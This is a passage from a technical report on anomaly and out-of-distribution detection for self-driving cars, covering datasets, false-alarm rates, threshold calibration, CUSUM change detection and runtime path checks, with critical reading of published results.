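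Scaling the weights between the smallest and largest error makes them sensitive to a single strange recording. If good driving has an error of 1, bad driving 10 and one sensor fault 100, the bad driving gets a weight of 0.91 and counts almost as much as good driving. Removing the most extreme errors before scaling would help.

This kind of weighting can't remove a habit that the checked drivers share. It also gives low weights to unusual but safe driving, such as following a parade float, which a detector needs in its normal data to avoid false alarms. To remove a shared habit such as tailgating, an engineer has to define it, perhaps as a headway below one second, and delete the data that matches. But a car that can measure headway could use the same rule to raise an alarm without a learned detector.

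Adding dangerous driving to the training data helps the driving model but can weaken the detector because, as Bogdoll notes, anomalies stop being anomalies for a network that has trained on them. If the detector is a separate autoencoder with its own training set, engineers can train the driving model on cut-ins and still have the autoencoder flag them. This is impossible with an MDN that both drives and scores its own uncertainty.

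### Where the recordings come from

Other sources offer more dangerous driving than R3, but each distorts the picture in its own way.

Researchers built the GTACrash dataset by running an automated script in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. *Collision Detection* (2022) reports that 72 hours of play produced 7,720 accident scenes and 3,661 scenes without accidents. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, says that the simulator cannot reproduce every pattern of accident and that the dataset omits common types such as sudden stops. The motorway cut-in, where the other car brakes after pulling in, may therefore be missing too. Accidents make up 68 per cent of the scenes, a share that cannot be used to estimate how often they happen on real roads.

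Naturalistic studies record ordinary people in their own cars. The largest, the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), fitted cameras and sensors to the cars of more than 3,000 American volunteers. These recordings contain crashes and near-crashes, but researchers have to find them. Searching for hard braking or swerving misses events in which the driver never noticed the danger and so didn't react.

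Dashcam collections are instead built around accidents. The Detection of Traffic Anomaly (DoTA) videos that Ji and colleagues used each contain an accident, and Nexar, a dashcam company, released 1,500 clips in 2025 that also include near-collisions. Accident labels differ between datasets. DoTA marks frames as abnormal only once the accident is inevitable. YouTubeCrash, the real-world companion to GTACrash, ends each clip as the accident starts, and *Collision Detection* describes labelling the two seconds before that as "accident". A detector could do well under one definition and badly under the other. YouTubeCrash also labels only the vehicle that causes the danger, so the car it is about to hit is labelled safe.

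Fleets of test vehicles record far more driving, but little of it is dangerous. *Data generation using simulation technology to improve perception mechanism of autonomous vehicles* (2022) suggests three reasons why recordings of danger are scarce: accidents are rare, drivers of sensor-equipped cars are unusually cautious, and companies are reluctant to release what they record.

Generated scenarios can fill some of the gaps. *Enhanced Transfer Learning for Autonomous Driving with Systematic Accident Simulation* (2020) varied encounters between two vehicles, which made contact in 29 per cent of about 1,000 runs. Bogdoll generates anomalies in simulation because creating them on real roads is often dangerous or infeasible. In both cases, the designers decide what can go wrong. *DeepCrashTest* (2020) partly avoids this problem by extracting the vehicles' paths from dashcam footage of real crashes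 and replaying them in a simulator. The simulated vehicles then move as the real ones did, apart from errors in the extracted paths.

| Source | Example | Size | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged track driving | R3 | 369 situations | Rehearsed, and only the milder dangers |
| Driving simulator | GTACrash | 7,720 accident scenes | Leaves out sudden stops |
| Naturalistic study | SHRP 2 | More than 3,000 drivers | Favours events where somebody reacted |
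| Dashcam videos | Nexar | 1,500 clips | One camera, and clips chosen for their events |
| Fleet recordings | Waymo's long-tail set | About 4,000 segments | Chosen for rarity, which is not the same as danger |
| Generated scenarios | Two-vehicle accident simulation | About 1,000 runs | Limited to what the designers varied |

### Mining ordinary driving for rare events

Waymo's researchers built the set in the table by mining, which means searching a large archive for the few moments worth keeping. They chose situations that make up less than 0.03 per cent of daily driving, to test end-to-end planners. An unsupervised detector can do part of the searching, and people can then label what it finds.

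Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, tried this on 100 hours of test drives on European roads. They cut the drives into six-second windows and described each by its relative change in speed, weather, road surface, camera image sharpness, lane-keeping quality, and a collision risk based on time-to-collision and sideways distance. They then fed the windows to a deep isolation forest.

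The deep version is meant to catch combinations that an ordinary isolation forest struggles with, such as a short gap at high speed. It first passes the data through 50 small neural networks with random, untrained weights. Each network mixes the features differently, so a combination hard to isolate in the original data may stand out in one of the mixtures. Six trees per network then make the usual random cuts. The method trains on the whole archive, including any dangerous driving, and relies on dangerous driving being rare.

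Nobody had labelled the archive, so the team wrote rules for "proxy" anomalies, such as poor lane keeping in heavy rain or a high collision risk. The rules matched 550 windows, about 2 per cent. Of the 100 windows that the deep forest scored highest, 84 were proxy anomalies, compared with 65 for an ordinary forest and 12 for 100 windows chosen at random.

The comparison between the forests is informative, but the 84 is weak evidence that the detector finds danger. The rules use the same features as the detector, so the test mainly measures whether the detector finds extreme values of its own inputs. Some rules describe sensor contradictions, such as heavy rain on a dry road. The speed feature is the drop in speed divided by the highest speed in the window, so it reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the car stops, even at a red light. Le and colleagues describe the result as detecting 84 per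 cent of the proxy anomalies, but 84 out of 550 is 15 per cent. If only 2 per cent of windows were proxies, a random hundred would contain twelve or more about once in a million draws, so either the 2 per cent or the twelve cannot mean what it appears to.

Le and colleagues also looked at video from the highest-scoring windows. In one, a car ahead changed lane abruptly without signalling, forcing the ego vehicle to brake suddenly. This is close to the motorway cut-in, and the method found it without any labelled example. They show only a few such cases and don't say how many of the windows they inspected were harmless.

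Mined recordings make a biased test set. If an archive contains 100 dangerous cut-ins and the mining tool finds 60, a new detector of a similar kind might catch 55 of those 60 but only 10 of the 40 that the tool missed. Its measured recall would be 92 per cent, although its true recall is 65 per cent. Engineers can reduce this bias by searching with several unrelated methods, including simple physical rules, and by having people review a random sample of driving.

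### Does staged or simulated danger carry over to real traffic?

*Real-time Prediction of Intermediate-Horizon Automotive Collision Risk* (2018) used 50,000 simulated scenes to help a model predict dangerous moments in the NGSIM recordings from US Highway 101. The simulated scenes significantly improved the model's average precision when it had few real examples to learn from. Because the recordings contain no collisions, the study counted a moment as dangerous when the time-to-collision was below 3 seconds. That threshold also catches many ordinary approaches to slow traffic, so the experiment does not show that simulated crashes help predict real ones.

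According to the 2025 survey, GTACrash showed that a larger synthetic dataset can compensate for a shortage of real accident videos. The other evidence is weaker. In the 2022 study of simulated data, camera networks trained on real and simulated images detected the pedestrian in the 2018 Uber crash earlier than networks trained only on real images, but this was a single video, and the task was to detect a person rather than to recognise danger. The 2020 accident simulation improved a driving model's training accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, but the transfer was to another simulator, not to real driving.

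Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well detectors transfer from staged driving on a test track to real driving. Oh and colleagues trained and tested within R3, so nobody knows whether the detector that ranks rehearsed near-collisions highest would do the same for real ones. Researchers could test this by scoring real near-crashes with the same two detectors and checking whether the differences between dangers remain. They would need recordings with tracked positions and speeds for up to five surrounding vehicles, which a single dashcam cannot measure nearly as well as the three laser scanners on the R3 car.

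## How many false alarms would a detector raise on the road?

Danger is far rarer in real traffic than in the R3 tests, where roughly 6 to 43 per cent of frames are dangerous. Since AUROC does not depend on prevalence, nearly all of a detector's alarms on the road can be false even if its AUROC is very good.

### Ten hours of driving

At ten frames per second, a monitor scores 360,000 frames in ten hours. Suppose one dangerous event happens in that time and lasts three seconds (30 frames), and the detector flags 80 per cent of dangerous frames. The table shows the result at four false-positive rates (the share of normal frames that the detector flags). All these rates are illustrative.

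| False-positive rate | True alarm frames | False alarm frames | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | about 18,000 | 0.13% |
| 1% | 24 | about 3,600 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 24 | about 360 | 6% |
| 0.01% | 24 | about 36 | 40% |

Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for the R3 scores, the detector in the first row has an AUROC of 0.96, higher than any result in that study. The detector in the last row needs an AUROC of 0.9994. That increase of about 0.04 means ranking about one-sixtieth as many pairs in the wrong order.

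Raising the first detector's threshold would not make it match the last detector. At a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent, the first detector would flag only 11 per cent of the dangerous frames, about three of the 30, and its precision would be 8 per cent.

### How rare is danger?

The 100-Car naturalistic driving study, now about twenty years old, covered 43,000 hours and two million miles around Washington, DC. *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios* extracted 760 near-crashes and 68 crashes from its data, or one near-crash every 57 hours. The true rate was probably somewhat higher, because the researchers deleted records with missing information.

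Fifty-seven hours contain about two million frames. If one three-second event occurred in that time, the detector in the first row would flag 102,000 normal frames and have a precision of 0.02 per cent. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent, precision would be about 10 per cent instead of 40 per cent.

Such rates depend on the definition of a near-crash. According to *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (McClafferty and Walker, 2024), the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute defines it as an unplanned situation in which somebody has to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre to avoid a crash, and succeeds. Software searches the recordings for triggers such as hard braking, and people then watch the video to confirm each event. *Recognizing safety-critical events from naturalistic driving data* notes that these triggers have low sensitivity and specificity,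 so they flag many harmless moments and miss some events, which the published rates therefore leave out.

The ratio of near-crashes to crashes also varies between studies. *Crashing Left vs. Right* counts 2,272 near-crashes and 1,465 crashes in the SHRP 2 recordings, or 1.6 near-crashes per crash, compared with 11 in the 100-Car data. Part of the difference may come from SHRP 2's broad definition of a crash, which includes any time a tyre leaves the roadway.

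Near-crashes also vary in how much they resemble crashes. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from SHRP 2 and supports using those of high and moderate severity in place of crashes. A monitor that should respond only to near-crashes of high or moderate severity has even fewer true events to detect.

The table converts several published rates into miles per event.

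| Event | Drivers | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| "Risky driving event" | Teenagers in a trial | 11 |
| Near-crash | 100-Car study | 2,600 |
| Crash of any severity | 100-Car study | 29,000 |
| Crash with a reported injury | Human benchmark for Waymo's cities | 265,000 |
| Police-reported crash | All US roads, 2024 | 533,000 |
| Crash with a reported injury | Waymo's driverless cars | 1.5 million |

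The first row comes from *In-Vehicle Feedback With or Without Parent Communication Training and Teenage Driving Behaviors*, which recorded 95 risky events, including speeding, per thousand miles. The same detector will have far higher precision if all such events count as danger than if only near-crashes do.

The police-reported figure comes from *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), in which NHTSA, the US road safety agency, counts 6.18 million crashes in 3.29 trillion vehicle miles. The human benchmark's rate for injury crashes alone is higher than this rate for all police-reported crashes, but the two are measured differently. The benchmark, which Waymo publishes on its own safety page, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's taxis drive most. It also counts every vehicle in a crash and adds an estimate for injury crashes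 not reported to the police.

A larger share of a monitor's alarms will be false in a safer car, because there are fewer dangerous events to detect. Waymo reports that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles up to June 2026, compared with 3.77 in its benchmark for human drivers. If near-crashes became rarer in the same proportion, the precision of a monitor with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would fall to less than a fifth of its value in a human-driven car.

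### Setting the threshold

The simplest threshold is a percentile of the scores on held-out normal driving, which is close to what Grewal and colleagues used. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, about 5 per cent of similar normal frames will score above it.

Conformal calibration turns this into a guarantee. With *n* held-out normal scores, a new score *s* gets the value

*p = (1 + number of held-out scores at or above s) / (n + 1)*

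and the alarm goes off if *p* is at most *α*, the false-positive rate that the engineer will accept. With 999 held-out scores and *α* = 0.05, that happens when no more than 49 of them are as high as the new one.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the new frame is normal, every ordering of the 1,000 scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 5 per cent chance of landing in the top 50. The scores do not have to follow a bell curve. Even a detector that assigned random scores would have the same guarantee, because the guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed dangers.

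The smallest possible *p* is 1/(*n* + 1), so a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent requires at least 9,999 held-out scores. With exactly that many, the alarm goes off only when the new score exceeds all of them. The guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. A single set of 9,999 independent scores has a 5 per cent chance of producing a true false-positive rate more than three times the target, which would mean over 108 false frames in ten hours instead of 36.

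At ten frames per second, 9,999 frames cover less than seventeen minutes of driving, and the assumption fails here. Successive frames are so alike that seventeen minutes on a quiet motorway contain only a handful of different situations. When the car leaves the motorway for a crowded city street, the scores for normal frames may exceed the threshold for minutes at a time.

The prediction errors of trajectory forecasters show this dependence. Guo and Su (2026) estimated how often the errors switch between a low and a high mode. For cars following one another on highways, the probability of a switch was 0.15 per time step, so a mode lasted nearly seven steps on average. Knowing the current error therefore helps predict the next one, which would be impossible if the frames were independent.

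An engineer can reduce the problem by calibrating on whole drives. The engineer runs the detector on 99 separate normal drives, records the highest score from each, and sets the threshold at the 95th lowest of these scores. If a new drive is exchangeable with those 99, it has a 5 per cent chance of containing any false alarm. With one-hour drives, about one hour of driving in twenty would contain a false alarm.

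This requires 99 hours of driving instead of 17 minutes, and the higher threshold makes the detector miss more danger. Whole drives aren't fully exchangeable either, because drives recorded in summer don't represent driving in January, and new driving software can change every score.

### Counting alarms instead of frames

A driver would experience a run of consecutive false frames as one alarm. If the 18,000 false frames come in runs of two seconds, they amount to 900 alarms in ten hours, or one every 40 seconds, which would still make the detector useless. At the strictest threshold, the 36 false frames might amount to only two alarms.

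Counting by event also changes recall, because an event usually counts as detected if the detector flags at least one frame during it. Under this rule, a detector that flagged 5 per cent of all frames at random would detect 79 per cent of the three-second events (1 − 0.95³⁰). Event recall is informative only if it is reported with the number of false alarms per hour and counts only alarms that come early enough to be useful.

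It is hard to raise alarms earlier without raising more false ones. Suppose that a score averages 0 in normal driving, with a standard deviation of 1, and rises by 1 per second once the danger begins. A threshold with a 5 per cent false-positive rate is at 1.64, so the score crosses it after 1.6 seconds. A threshold with a 0.01 per cent rate is at 3.72, which the score would not reach before the three-second event ended. McClafferty and Walker note that in a near-crash, the driver often starts to react two seconds or less before the potential impact.

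A common way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only after several flagged frames in a row. If each normal frame had an independent 5 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, three in a row would occur about 45 times in ten hours, and waiting for them would delay an alarm by only 0.2 seconds. But if falsely flagged frames come in two-second runs, nearly every run contains three in a row, and the rule removes almost no false alarms.

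### Adding up the evidence

CUSUM, the running total described earlier, uses the size of each score as well as the number of high ones. E. S. Page published the rule in 1954 for industrial inspection:

*S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)*

Here *x_t* is the new score and *k* is the allowance. The detector raises an alarm when *S_t* exceeds the threshold *h*. In the invented run below, the scores are prediction residuals in metres, *k* is 0.7 and *h* is 1.5. The traffic changes at frame 4.

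| Frame | Residual *x_t* | *x_t − k* | Total *S_t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.1 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.9 | +0.2 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1.2 | +0.5 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 1.3 | +0.6 | 1.7, alarm |

If normal traffic sometimes produced residuals of 1.4 metres, a single-frame threshold would have to be higher than that, and it would miss this change. Without the maximum with zero, a long stretch of accurate forecasts would push the total far below zero, and after a later change the total would have to climb back up before the alarm could go off.

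When the score densities before and after the change, *f* and *g*, are known, statisticians replace *x_t − k* with the log-likelihood ratio ln(*g*(*x_t*)/*f*(*x_t*)). If *f* and *g* are bell curves of equal width, this ratio is *x_t − k* times a constant, with *k* halfway between their means, so the rule is the same except for its scale.

The theory of quickest change detection explains why this is attractive. As *h* goes up, the average delay grows roughly in proportion, while the average time between false alarms grows exponentially. The theory also limits how fast any detector can be. For a long average time *T* between false alarms, the shortest possible average delay is roughly

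*ln T / D*

where *D* is the average log-likelihood ratio per frame after the change. For two bell curves *d* standard deviations apart, *D* is *d²*/2. One false alarm in ten hours means *T* = 360,000 frames, so ln *T* is 12.8.

| AUROC on single frames | Shift *d* | Shortest average delay at ten frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 1.00 | 2.6 s |
| 0.835 | 1.38 | 1.3 s |
| 0.90 | 1.82 | 0.8 s |
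| 0.96 | 2.49 | 0.4 s |

The second row matches reconstruction error on R3's crossroad near-collisions. At one false alarm per ten hours, even an ideal rule for adding up that score across frames would take 1.3 seconds on average to raise an alarm. The calculation assumes independent frames, but real frames repeat much of the same evidence, so real delays would be longer.

### Two detectors for trajectory predictors

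*Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) describes a detector that keeps a separate running total and threshold for each error mode. At every step, the detector updates only the total for the mode more likely to have produced the current error.

The tests used two predictors and three datasets: NGSIM for highways, nuScenes for mixed city traffic and ApolloScape for dense city traffic. Guo and Su altered the recorded tracks to create a change at a known moment, using physically possible alterations designed to make the forecasts worse.

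The average delay was 8.2 steps when the detector had the exact distribution of errors after the change, 9.1 steps when it had only their mean and variance, and 12.4 steps when it had no information about them. The paper's main results assume that the detector has the exact distribution, which a car entering an unknown situation cannot have. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, reports delays of 3, 5 and 8 samples for three versions of CUSUM, and 14 steps in one worked example.

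A step can be a tenth of a second in NGSIM, but nuScenes has labeled frames only twice a second, and at that rate 8.2 steps would last 4.1 seconds.

In the 2025 results, the mode-aware detector had a good AUROC (0.93) but a poor average precision (0.11) on one predictor. That precision is still well above chance, since another method with an AUROC close to chance (0.48) had an average precision of 0.008. The 0.008 figure suggests that a little under one per cent of the test cases were abnormal. In the 100-Car data, counting three seconds per near-crash, the share of dangerous frames would be about five hundred times smaller.

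The paper's false-alarm figures are hard to interpret because two tables give very different results for the same detector. The paper defines the false-alarm rate as one divided by the average time to a false alarm, so the rates of 0.034 to 0.036 in one table would mean a false alarm about every 29 steps. In the other table, the average time is between 2,200 and 3,000 steps. Even these longer times are far from one false alarm in ten hours. At ten steps per second, 2,200 steps take less than four minutes, which would mean more than 160 false alarms in ten hours.

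The 2026 method compares samples instead of using explicit distributions. It groups the errors into blocks of 50, forms pairs of consecutive errors, and measures how far the pairs in each block are from the pairs in normal driving. It then applies the CUSUM rule to these distances, with an offset *ζ* in place of *k*. Because the pairs show how one error follows another, the method can detect a change in that pattern even if the sizes of the errors stay the same.

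Guo and Su give two guarantees for this method. The average delay, even for the least favourable moment of change, grows at most in proportion to the threshold *b*. The average time to a false alarm is at least *m* × exp(*qb*), where *m* is the block length and *q* is a positive constant.

These results assume that the errors follow a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved mode switches at random with fixed probabilities and each error depends only on the current mode. They also assume that the reference for normal driving is correct. The change must be large enough, because the limit on the delay grows without bound as the distance between normal and changed errors approaches a certain minimum. To get the number of false alarms per hour from the formula, somebody must first work out *q* for the car's own traffic.

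The experiments do not follow the theory closely. Guo and Su set *ζ* to the average distance of normal blocks. Subtracting this average leaves zero on average, so in normal driving the running total would wander instead of tending downwards as they state, and the time to a false alarm would not grow exponentially. The reported delay of 17.5 steps is also too short for separate blocks of 50, where the alarm can go off only at the end of a block. A footnote mentions a sliding window, which would explain the shorter delay, but the theorems are about separate blocks.

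The method outperformed the alternatives on all three datasets, with AUROCs from 0.84 to 0.93. When set to catch 95 per cent of the altered cases, it wrongly flagged 24 per cent of normal ones on NGSIM, 31 per cent on nuScenes and 39 per cent on ApolloScape. The best alternative wrongly flagged 36, 43 and 51 per cent.

Guo and Su measured the 17.5-step delay at an average time to false alarm of "about 2", but they give no unit. If this is a base-ten logarithm, as in their 2025 paper, it means about 100 steps. At ten steps per second, the detector would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds, or about 3,600 in ten hours. Reducing this to one false alarm in ten hours would require a much higher threshold, which would make the delay considerably longer.

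### Is there time to wait in a cut-in?

In the motorway cut-in, if the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle does not react, they collide after 1.4 seconds. At ten steps per second, an alarm 8.2 steps after the braking starts would leave 0.6 seconds before the collision, and one after 12.4 steps would leave less than 0.2 seconds. An alarm after 17.5 steps would come after the collision.

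The sideways movement begins before the braking, so the total may already be rising by then. But both Guo and Su detectors are designed to tolerate brief periods of high error, including those that cut-ins cause. Their tests don't resemble a cut-in either. In the 2026 paper, the altered tracks stay within 1 metre of the originals to keep vehicles in their lanes, while a cut-in moves a car about 3.5 metres sideways, into another lane.

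CUSUM raises an alarm at once if a single residual exceeds *h* + *k*, but the residual takes time to grow. A car braking at 8 m/s² is only 1 metre short of a constant-speed forecast after half a second. The detectors also average the error over the whole forecast path, which dilutes a sudden change. Half a second into a manoeuvre, the latest three-second forecast that can be scored in full was made two and a half seconds before the manoeuvre began, so only its last sixth covers the manoeuvre.

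A check on the current gap and speed catches the cut-in faster, because a gap of eight metres at 100 km/h is too small regardless of the forecasts. Gradual detection can run alongside it to catch lasting changes, such as snow, a sensor drifting out of alignment or an ego driver who has been weaving for a minute.

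## What should the car do when an alarm is raised?

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. Leaving more room helps when another driver cuts in, but not when the car's own planner is steering towards a kerb.

| Cause | Evidence | First response | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another driver is behaving dangerously | Small or shrinking gap, large prediction residual | Leave more room or yield | Brake hard |
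| The ego vehicle's planner is unreliable | Planned path hits something or leaves the road | Reject the path and try the next one | Switch to a simpler planner or come to a safe stop |
| The situation is merely unfamiliar | High OOD score, but no conflict with the planned path | Slow down and record the scene | Ask a remote operator |

The car can't choose between these rows from an OOD score alone, because all three causes can raise the score. It also needs physical checks on the gap, its speed and the planned path. A remote operator takes time to understand a scene, so the car must already be somewhere it can wait safely when it asks for help.

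### The cut-in, from detection to braking

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car travels 15 metres during a half-second delay. In the motorway cut-in, both cars are travelling at 100 km/h, eight metres apart. Suppose the other car takes two seconds to move across and then brakes at 8 m/s². The ego vehicle needs 0.5 seconds to detect a change, 0.1 seconds to choose a response and 0.2 seconds to build up brake pressure. It travels 22 metres in those 0.8 seconds.

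| Response of the ego vehicle | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Collision at 41 km/h |
| Hard braking, 1.3 s after the other car brakes | Collision at 37 km/h |
| Hard braking, 0.8 s after the other car brakes | Collision at 23 km/h |
| Gentle braking 0.8 s after the sideways movement begins, then hard braking | Both cars stop, about 10 metres apart |

The table gives the difference in speed between the two cars at impact, and hard braking means 8 m/s² for both. If the ego vehicle waits for the other car to brake, it must reach full braking within 0.29 seconds to avoid a collision. The response in the last row works because gentle braking at 3 m/s² during the lane change has already slowed the ego vehicle by 13 km/h and widened the gap to ten metres. The alarm therefore has to respond to the sideways movement, even though it is less certain at that point that anything is wrong.

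### A planner that steers into the kerb

*Drive the Thoughts* shows a different kind of planner error in Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model that outputs a short explanation of its intended manoeuvre with each path. In one case, the path turned left into a kerb, which did not match the explanation.

In 100 cases with a sound explanation, the path contradicted the explanation 26 times. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 consistent ones. Rejecting every contradictory path would remove seven of the nine unsafe paths, but also 19 safe ones. These figures come from human labels, and the researchers had already excluded 50 cases in which the explanation was unreliable. A car would have to judge automatically whether the explanation is reliable and whether the path contradicts it.

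Suppose the car is travelling at 36 km/h and its planned path crosses the kerb 15 metres ahead. The car travels one metre during a check that takes 0.1 seconds. If the planner has another path that stays on the road, the car can switch to it without braking, so rejecting a safe path by mistake may do little harm. If every path fails the check, a simpler planner can follow the lane and brake at 4 m/s², which stops the car after another 12.5 metres.

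At 100 km/h, the same braking takes 96 metres and leaves the car stationary in a motorway lane. To stop safely there, the car has to reach the hard shoulder or an exit, so the simpler planner must be able to steer as well as brake.

### The cost of braking for nothing

In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in an estimated 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. Drivers reported that the cars braked without warning at highway speeds, often repeatedly in one drive. The cars were using driver-assistance features, not an OOD monitor, but a monitor that triggered the brakes too easily would cause the same problem.

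If the car responds to an alarm by braking to a halt, the main danger is to the car behind. At 100 km/h, a driver following 20 metres behind who brakes equally hard has to start braking within 0.72 seconds to avoid a collision.

Whether a response is worthwhile depends on the detector's precision, *p*. If the response prevents harm *B* when the alarm is correct and causes harm *C* when it is false, it is worthwhile when

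*p > C / (B + C)*

If gentle slowing prevents 100 units of harm when it is needed and causes 1 unit when it is unnecessary, it is worthwhile at a precision above about 1 per cent. If hard braking prevents 200 units but causes 50 when it is unnecessary, the precision has to exceed 20 per cent. At the precisions calculated earlier for ten hours of driving, neither response is worthwhile at 0.13 per cent, only gentle slowing is worthwhile at 6 per cent, and both are worthwhile at 40 per cent. Recording the scene causes almost no harm, so it can be worthwhile even when nearly all alarms are false.

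### Refining a planner's path

Recent simulator studies have tested whether adding a layer that checks a planner's paths and provides a fallback reduces collisions. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added such a layer to VAD, the planner from the audit described earlier. VAD's decisions moved the car in this study, but not in the audit.

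The layer starts from VAD's path and generates alternatives that brake, continue or move aside. It predicts where other road users will be over the next three seconds and discards any alternative that comes within 5 centimetres of them. The car follows the best remaining path. If none remains, it follows the centre of its route at its current speed, although a forward radar can still slow or stop it.

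On the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, collisions fell from 117 with VAD alone to 97 with the extra layer. The car also travelled further, so the collision rate fell by a larger proportion, from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre. The share of routes completed successfully rose from 20.9 to 28.6 per cent. In a test on 36 routes, removing the clearance check increased collisions from 10 to 17 over almost the same distance, which suggests the check itself helps.

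The trigger is an explicit rule, not an OOD score. The rule relies on VAD's forecasts, so a path can pass it and still conflict with a movement VAD did not predict. Hu and colleagues use only the most probable forecast for each road user. When they required a path to clear every forecast with a probability of at least 10 per cent, the share of moments with no acceptable path rose from 11.2 to 22.6 per cent.

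Explicit rules can also cause unnecessary braking. The radar rule limits speed to

*v = −aT + √((aT)² + 2a(d − 2))*

where *d* is the distance to the object ahead in metres, *a* is 4 m/s² and *T* is 0.4 seconds. The rule applies whenever the gap is shrinking and treats the object as stationary. Forty metres behind a lorry travelling at nearly 100 km/h, it would slow the ego vehicle to 57 km/h. The simulated planner had a top speed of 54 km/h, so the experiment did not test the rule at motorway speeds.

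### Checking paths and planning a recovery

*AutoAgent0* (2026), released in October, goes further by planning a way out after it rejects a path. It leaves the driving model unchanged and gives each proposed path a score:

*score = G × (5T + 5P + 2L) / 12*

*T* is 1 if the path passes a time-to-collision test and 0 if it fails. *P* measures progress along the route, from 0 to 1. *L* is 1 if the path ends close enough to a lane centre and 0 otherwise. *G* is 0 if the path leads to a predicted collision within a set time, ends off the road, or fails the time-to-collision test because of a pedestrian.

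A path needs a score of at least 0.43 to pass. Stopping safely in the lane scores 7/12, or 0.58, so it passes. A path that makes full progress but fails the time-to-collision test because of another car also scores 0.58, so it can pass if no collision is predicted soon enough to set *G* to zero. Recovery is therefore triggered by explicit rules about the path and the progress of the drive, not by an OOD score.

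If every path fails, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, chooses from fifteen manoeuvres such as waiting, reversing or passing an obstacle. Ordinary software turns the choice into a path, which is checked against the same rules. If the path fails, the model receives the reasons and chooses again. It has up to three attempts, and the car brakes if none succeeds.

The main test used Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with 100 ordinary routes and 100 matching routes that contain unfamiliar hazards. The baseline was SparseDriveV2, a camera-based planner.

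| System | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| Path checks, with braking as the fallback | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| The same, with corrections to the detected objects | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| The same, with recovery planning | 0.145 | 83.4% |

The full system had 67 per cent fewer collisions than the planner alone. Braking prevented even more collisions, but it left some cars stuck until time ran out. Recovery planning got more cars to their destinations, but with more collisions than braking. Which version is better depends on how much worse a collision is than a blocked road.

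Some of the improvement comes from better sensing. SparseDriveV2 uses only cameras, while the added system also uses laser scanners, radar and a detector partly trained in CARLA. With BridgeDrive, a planner that already had a laser scanner, the success rate rose only from 85.0 to 90.3 per cent.

Stricter checks also caused more timeouts. On 34 of the routes, the usual threshold of 0.43 gave 0.059 collisions per route and two timeouts. Raising it to 0.84 eliminated the collisions but increased the timeouts to twelve. Passengers may also notice the interventions. On NavSafe-∞, a more realistic-looking benchmark, the runtime raised SparseDriveV2's success rate from 48.8 to 63.6 per cent but lowered its comfort score from 93.4 to 76.0.

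### Would an OOD trigger work as well?

*AutoAgent0* also compares its runtime with other monitors around the same planner, on 160 of the Fail2Drive routes. One slows the car when the planner's scores for its candidate paths suggest uncertainty. Another, an anomaly detector adapted from an earlier system called AESOP, compares a text description of the scene with descriptions of normal scenes.

| Monitor | Trigger | Successful routes |
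|---|---|---|
| None | None | 63.8% |
| Uncertainty monitor | Uncertain choice between paths | 46.3% |
| Adapted AESOP | Unusual scene | 48.8% |
| Adapted AESOP with *AutoAgent0*'s manoeuvres | Unusual scene | 61.3% |
| Safe-distance rule | Too little distance | 55.6% |
| *AutoAgent0* | Rules about the path and progress | 83.8% |

The uncertainty monitor and the anomaly detector both did worse than no monitor. The safe-distance rule did too, so explicit rules alone do not explain *AutoAgent0*'s advantage. The anomaly detector's result improved by 12.5 points when it had better manoeuvres to choose from, which suggests that the car's response to an alarm matters a great deal. The comparison reports success rates but not collisions, so a monitor that prevented crashes by stopping too often would score poorly.

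In one recorded case, the uncertainty monitor raised a warning before the car hit a pedestrian, but the warning did not last for the three consecutive updates needed to trigger braking. A fairer test of OOD detection would keep the recovery system fixed and change only the trigger.

The simulator paused while the vision-language model was working, so none of these results shows that the full recovery system could act in time on a road. The model, Claude Opus 5 in the main tests, typically took 4.7 seconds to answer, and a car at 30 m/s travels 141 metres in that time. Checking a batch of paths typically took only 0.08 seconds, or 2.4 metres of travel. A real car would have to use the fast check to brake or change path immediately, and use the slower model only once it was safe to wait. The system from Hu and colleagues is also too slow for its intended 20 decisions per second, since the planner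 and the added layer together take about 0.23 seconds.

### What do the safety rules require?

ISO 21448, a voluntary international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when no component has failed. For example, a camera may work as designed but be unable to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and requires developers to look for the unknown hazardous ones and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

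It does not require OOD detection. "Unknown" here means unknown to the developers, not absent from the training data. A cut-in, for example, is a known hazard even if the driving model has never trained on one. An OOD monitor can still help by recording strange scenes for engineers to examine, since some may contain hazards nobody had considered.
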